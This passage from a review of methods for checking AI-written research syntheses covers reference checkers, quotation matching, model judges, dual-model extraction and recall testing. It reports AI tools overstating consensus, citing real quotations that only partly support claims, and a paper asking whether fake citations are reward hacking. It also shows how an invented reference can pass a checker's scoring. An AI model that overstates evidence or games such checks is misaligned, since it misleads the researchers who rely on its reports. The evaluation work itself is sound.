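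| Codex | 27 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 79 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

Both reviewers thought the syntheses were fairly accurate, and both gave every tool a lower score for insight than for accuracy. Schultz still rated Claude Code's synthesis highly for insight, while reviewer B found little insight in any of them. The two gave the same score only 24% of the time, so it's unclear from the study which tool wrote the best synthesis. The prompt may have lowered the insight scores, because it set strict rules against unsupported statements but didn't ask for interpretation.

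One of those rules was not to describe anything as a consensus unless the papers demonstrated it. All three tools still overstated how far the papers agreed, and NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus". This happened under a theme that asked for areas of agreement, which may have encouraged the tools to find some. The researchers tested only one prompt and ran each tool once, so they couldn't check whether different wording would have helped.

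In another case, a tool repeated an error from the literature. It described the plume as warm and moist, as several later papers do, although the 1968 paper describes warm, dry air above a moist layer. A reader who checked the tool's description against one of those later papers would not find the mistake. To catch it, the reader would have to know the original description or notice that the papers conflict.

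The tools also missed a way to reconcile some of the papers. Scientists disagree about whether the dry air comes from Spain or from Africa, and Schultz noted that none of the three syntheses accounted for the fact that Spain lies on the path from Africa. Air could start over Africa and cross Spain on the way north, so papers tracing it to either place could be right.

The best evidence that a tool could detect conflicts came from the last step, where the tools proposed future research. NotebookLM repeated gaps that the papers had already named. Codex and Claude Code worked out others, several close to the recommendations in Schultz's review, though all three tools strayed into broader subjects. Claude Code pointed out that some papers call the dry air the plume while others use the name for the moist air beneath it, the inconsistency behind the repeated error. The prompt helped by asking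 about the different uses of the term and about moisture. Schultz's review had also been public for more than a year, so Claude Opus 5 may have learned about the problem in training.

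## How are synthesis errors caught, and which slip through?

Suppose a report cites Smith's trial for the claim that "drug A prevents strokes in adults" and leaves out two larger trials that found no benefit. The report could pass several of the quickest checks and still be wrong, because those checks cover the least.

### Does the reference exist?

A reference checker splits each reference into its title, authors, journal, year and identifier, looks for the closest real paper in scholarly databases and compares the details. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found 33 invented or otherwise wrong. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, tested their own checker, CiteTracer, alongside chatbots and older tools. They took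 real references and changed one detail, such as the title or the year, in about half.

| Checker | References tested | Bad references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 104 from three documents | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 104 from three documents | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 104 from three documents | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 104 from three documents | 73% | 75% |
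| HalluCiteChecker | 104 from three documents | 55% | 28% |
| CiteTracer | Altered on purpose | 99.8% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Altered on purpose | 97% | 6% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | Altered on purpose | 87% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Altered on purpose | 46% | 3% |
| Hallucinator | Altered on purpose | 24% | 3% |

HalRef flagged real references as often as bad ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart in this test. Hallucinator caught 88% of the bad references in one test but 24% in the other, largely because it checks titles and authors and can miss a wrong year or journal.

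The low false-alarm rates in the second test are probably lower than they would be in practice, because Li and colleagues took their real references from the kind of database that checkers search, where each could be found. A genuine government report or old book may not be in any such database, and a checker can't distinguish an unlisted work from one that doesn't exist. In the first test, mistakes in reading references from PDFs added to the false alarms.

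When invented references are rare, even a 3% false-alarm rate can mean that most flags are wrong. Badalova and Mayr cite an estimate that 0.27% of the references in PubMed Central papers from 2025 were invented. Among 10,000 such references, CiteTracer would catch all or nearly all of the 27 invented ones and wrongly flag about 330 real ones. In a chatbot's list where one reference in ten is invented, about three in four flags would be correct.

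Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, show how a fake can pass. They gave the AtomGPT checker 100 invented references from papers accepted at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. It called 66 probable fakes, gave 28 a middling "partial" rating and passed 6 as verified. The checker's score is 60% title match, 25% author match and 15% journal match, and if the journal is missing, the title score stands in for it. A fake with a real paper's title, a third of the right authors and no journal therefore gets:

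0.60 × 100 + 0.25 × 33.3 + 0.15 × 100 = 83.3

A reference needs a score of 80 to count as "verified". Giving author names more weight in the score would help catch invented references, which often have believable titles but authors who match no real paper. Neralla and colleagues included no genuine references in their test, so they could not measure false alarms.

A checker that is accurate on one batch may be less accurate on the next. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), researchers found disagreement with only 4.3% of their software's matches between references and real works, and then accepted such matches. In a later phase, a manual check disagreed with 40% (95% confidence interval 22% to 61%).

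### Is the quotation in the source?

If a report quotes its sources, a program can search each source for the quoted words. An exact search will find any altered quotation, but it also rejects harmless changes. In *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions on Canadian law, a model often joined the opening of a legal provision to the relevant subparagraph and left out the text between them. These quotations were valid, but they didn't appear in the law as continuous text. The researchers therefore tried an exact match first, then ignored differences in spacing and punctuation, and finally looked for each fragment separately.

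Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how much the choice of matching rule affects quotation checks. They asked 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines and told them to back every claim with a quotation. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 69% of quotations were acceptable when the researchers allowed for formatting differences and marked omissions, but only 45% matched exactly. An exact search would have rejected about a third of Haiku's acceptable quotations, compared with one in 200 for Claude Opus 5.

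Models often supported their claims with quotations that were genuine but did not fully prove them. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. In one answer, it wrote that a pregnant woman should be told about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quoted sentence gave the dose and not the week. GPT-5-mini did best, with 78.3% of claims fully supported.

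When another model searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had been given, it found most of the missing support, raising the supported share to 85.1%. The quotations were usually too short rather than misleading, but someone reading only the answer and its quotations couldn't have known that. The weather study found a similar gap. Two tools quoted every passage exactly but often misjudged how much a paper covered the Spanish plume.

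### Does the source support the sentence?

The next check is to give a model the sentence and its cited source and ask whether the source supports the sentence. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) builds a test of this from a long report with deliberate errors. One altered sentence cites a calculus textbook for the claim that the Taylor series, a way of approximating functions, is a finite sum. The textbook is relevant, but it describes an infinite sum, so the sentence should fail.

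The eight models in the test rejected between about 86% and nearly 100% of the altered sentences, depending on the type of error, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the sentences that the source supported. Based on the published scores, GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected the fewest supported sentences (18%) but let through about 14% of unsupported ones, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected the most (47%) and let through about 2%.

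Only 18% of the sentences in this test were supported. In a more typical report, perhaps 80 of 100 would be. GPT-5.4-mini would then catch 17 of the 20 unsupported sentences and wrongly flag about 15 supported ones. GPT-OSS-120B would catch 19 or 20 but wrongly flag 38, and a reader might well start ignoring its flags.

Models can also be too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers judged 80 claims from AI-written reports and agreed with a model 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported them. In 85% of the disagreements, the model passed a claim the researcher rejected. The two results fit together if models are good at spotting a wrong date but often miss that a source supports only part of a sentence. Partial support is the more common problem in real reports, so tests with planted errors may overstate how well this check works.

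A wrong citation is especially hard to catch when the source is on the right subject. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested this with court decisions by replacing the cited page with another page from the same case. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the swaps with a 4.1% false-alarm rate. GPT-5.4, when set to reason first, caught 59.8% with a 13.1% false-alarm rate. The models tended to accept a page if it discussed the same dispute. The scientific equivalent would be citing a real stroke trial for a result it didn't produce.

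This check also depends on how software divides a report into claims. *GANDR* (2026), another legal tool, found 87.5% of the claims that law-trained annotators questioned, and 80.2% of its flags were correct. But the annotators saw only the claims the software had picked out, so these figures don't account for any claims it dropped.

### How good are models as judges?

Much of the evidence on AI summaries, including several of the results above, comes from one model marking the work of another. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) report one of the more discouraging tests of whether models can do this. They took 1,001 answers from a moderated science forum on Reddit and used a model to insert an error into each, for example by changing "your DNA" to "your RNA". People then checked that the altered answers were plausible and wrong.

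Wang and colleagues tested nine models, which were Gemma 3 in four sizes (1B, 4B, 12B and 27B), Llama 3.2 in two (1B and 3B), Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Guessing would be right half the time. Gemma 3 27B correctly judged 71% of single answers and GPT-4o 67%. When GPT-4o saw the true and false versions side by side, its accuracy fell to 60%. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing answers is harder than judging one alone, but Gemma 3 12B improved from 65% on single answers to 71% on pairs. Finding the error was harder still. GPT-4o located a swapped term in 47% of cases, and when the models guessed wrong, they mostly chose text unrelated to the error.

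These models are old, but that only partly explains their results. GPT-4o-mini judged 62% of the single answers correctly in ReFACT. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), the same model sorted citation problems into categories and agreed closely with the majority of three human annotators (kappa 0.79 to 0.88). ReFACT required it to know the science, whereas the citation task gave it defined categories to apply.

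Newer judges can be almost perfect on a narrow question. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 Pro matched the human labels on 99.7% of 300 reports when judging whether each report adopted a particular false conclusion. Broader questions remain difficult. Leung and colleagues used six models to label their citation test. On the factual-support cases where those models disagreed, each model matched the human's final decision only 43% to 67% of the time. An average score hides this weakness because it includes the easy cases, most of which don't need a judge.

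### Does a second model find the same value?

Two models can extract the same data separately, as two people often do, but comparing their answers works well only if they make different mistakes.

Suppose two models each get 10% of values wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of values (0.10 × 0.10). If they share half of their errors, perhaps because a table is badly laid out, both are wrong on 5% of values, or more if their other errors sometimes coincide.

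| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Largest share of matching answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

Matching answers from the pair with shared errors can be wrong nearly five times as often as those from the pair with independent errors. The pair with shared errors still looks better, because it agrees more often and leaves a person fewer disagreements to settle. The gap in error rates could be wider in practice, because two models that misread a number independently will rarely produce the same wrong number.

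Khan and colleagues (2025) found that agreement between two models separates accurate extractions from inaccurate ones. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a survey of such work, reports 94% accuracy where GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed, compared with about 80% for single models. If two models each got 20% of values wrong independently, at most about 6% of their matching answers would be wrong, and only if they made the same mistake whenever both were wrong. The observed 6% error rate therefore suggests that the two models share some errors. The comparison is rough because the 80% is an overall figure for single models.

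### How EviSearch uses disagreement

*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fills in a table of 133 items for each trial of treatments for a type of advanced prostate cancer. The system uses disagreement to list values for people to review.

1. One agent reads the whole paper, including images of its pages. A second searches the text and reads only the pages it retrieves.
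2. A third extracts the values itself before it sees the other two sets of answers, then chooses a final value for each cell.
3. A verifier reads the cited page and works out its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. Each value gets a page number and a supporting quotation.
4. If the first two agents disagree, or the verifier can't reproduce the value, the cell goes to a person.

EviSearch scored 91.70% without human help, slightly below the 92.27% its search agent scored alone. Its advantage is in choosing which cells a person should review. It sent 15.6% of cells for review, and 27% of those contained errors. These cells held 40% of all the errors in the table, whereas a random selection of the same size would have held 15.6% on average.

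These figures imply that about 10.5% of all cells were wrong, that EviSearch flagged about 13% of the correct cells, and that about 7.5% of the cells it didn't flag were wrong. All the agents and the verifier run on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, so they are likely to share errors. The verifier reproduced 98.9% of the values, a much higher share than the accuracy score suggests were right, although some of the lost points were for blank cells.

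A stricter rule would not have fixed this. When Ahuja and colleagues removed every value that the verifier couldn't reproduce, 53% of the removed values were correct. The verifier had often failed to find the number on the page.

### Looking for contrary evidence

None of these checks would find the two larger trials that contradict Smith's. To find them, someone has to search for evidence against the claim, such as trials in which drug A made no difference or increased strokes. The sceptical pass in the smoothing study does this, but only within the documents a report already cites.

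ContraCrow, which searches more widely, caught about 53% of false statements in its main test and flagged 7% of true ones. At those rates, an empty search is only mildly reassuring. If there was a 30% chance beforehand that some study contradicted the claim, the chance after finding nothing is:

(0.30 × 0.47) / (0.30 × 0.47 + 0.70 × 0.93) = 0.18

A second search with different terms or another database would further reduce the number of missed papers, though by less if both searches miss the same paywalled ones. No search of published papers will find a trial that its investigators never published.

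### Do people catch what the software misses?

Most guidance on AI in research relies on a person checking the output, but people miss errors that a database search would catch. Each of the 100 invented NeurIPS references had passed three to five expert referees, according to Neralla and colleagues. This count doesn't give a miss rate, because invented references that referees caught would not have reached the published papers, and referees seldom try to look up every reference.

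People can also wrongly accept a citation because its source is on the right subject. For *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of biomedical research agents, one of the researchers, who was not a medical expert, checked 50 citations by reading the cited papers' titles and abstracts. Many of these citations were chosen because a model had flagged them. The researcher judged that 6 cited the wrong paper. Claude Opus flagged 11 and a GLM model flagged 18, and both flagged 5 of the researcher's 6. It would take an expert to tell whether the models were too strict or the researcher accepted papers that merely matched the topic.

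Experts can't always settle whether a judgement is right either, because they disagree with each other. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* cites earlier studies in which human reviewers agreed on as few as 16% of judgements about bias. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, a test of an AI review platform called ISLaR, the human reviewers had disagreed on 61.0% of the items that the platform extracted wrongly. The same items seem to be hard for both people and models, so a single human checker may miss the same errors as the model.

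People may also defer to the model. Experts who saw ContraCrow's reasoning agreed with 70% of the contradictions it flagged, and those who judged the evidence without seeing that reasoning probably agreed with fewer. Few experiments have directly tested deference in evidence reviews. Researchers could run one by planting errors in extracted data and randomly assigning reviewers to see the model's answer before or after giving their own.

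Projected gains from human review are best treated as upper limits. Ahuja and colleagues estimate that checking the flagged cells would raise EviSearch's score from 91.70% to 95.22%, but they assume the reviewer corrects every error in those cells. A reviewer who corrected 70% of them would raise it to about 94.2%. Since nearly three in four flagged cells are correct, a tired reviewer could easily start approving them all.

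Checking also takes time. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of errors in deep research reports, each annotation task took about 10 minutes. If each claim in a report took that long, a person would need nearly seven hours to check 40 claims. Screening an abstract is quicker, but there are more abstracts to get through. The ISLaR software took 3 seconds per abstract and human reviewers took 66, so 5,000 abstracts would take the software about 4 hours and a person about 92. Having someone reread every abstract to check the software would lose most of the time saved.

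### Testing for what is missing

The checks on references, quotations and sentences all start from what is in the report, so they can't catch a study it leaves out. Omissions are common. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, OpenAI's o3-mini made 164 errors, of which 83 were failures to report information that was in the source and only 14 were inventions.

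EviSearch has the same weakness. When both agents leave a cell blank, that counts as agreement, so the cell isn't sent to a person for review. Reviewing those cells as well would raise the score from 95.22% to 98.04%, but a person would have to check 63.4% of the table instead of 15.6%.

To check whether a search misses relevant papers, reviewers can list papers it should find, run the search and count how many appear. If it finds 15 of 20, the estimated recall is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 91%. The estimate will be too high if the list consists of famous papers, which are easy to find. To learn whether the search misses contrary results, reviewers need to include small or obscure studies that report them.

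Some screening tools rank records by how relevant they seem, and reviewers read down the list until they think they have found everything relevant. According to *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS*, there are no validated rules for when to stop. Reviewers could check for missed studies by reading a random sample of the records they were about to discard, but the sample would have to be large. If they read 300 of 10,000 and found nothing relevant, as many as 1.2% of the records could still be relevant, or about 120 studies.

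Planting contradictions in papers tests whether a system notices a conflict in the text it is given. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 AI conference papers, one per copy. They used a model to map how the claims in each paper depended on one another, then altered statements at different distances from the main claim and had AI systems review the papers. The systems missed more of the contradictions further from the main claim, so a conflict over a dose or a subgroup could slip through more easily than one over the headline result.

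OpenAI's o3 checked whether each review had identified the planted contradiction. It was right on 99.9% of a sample of unaltered papers but recognised only 86.8% of genuine detections in a separate check, so a system that found half the contradictions would be credited with about 43%. The planted contradictions may have been easier to find than natural errors. People who read 50 of them judged that 34% didn't follow smoothly from the surrounding text.

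The same method could test a summary of many papers. Someone could add an invented trial with a contrary result to the files, ask for a summary and check whether it mentions the trial. They would need to repeat the test many times, because a system that mentioned the trial in ten out of ten tests could still have a true rate as low as 69%. They would also have to remove the invented trial before anyone used the files for a real review.
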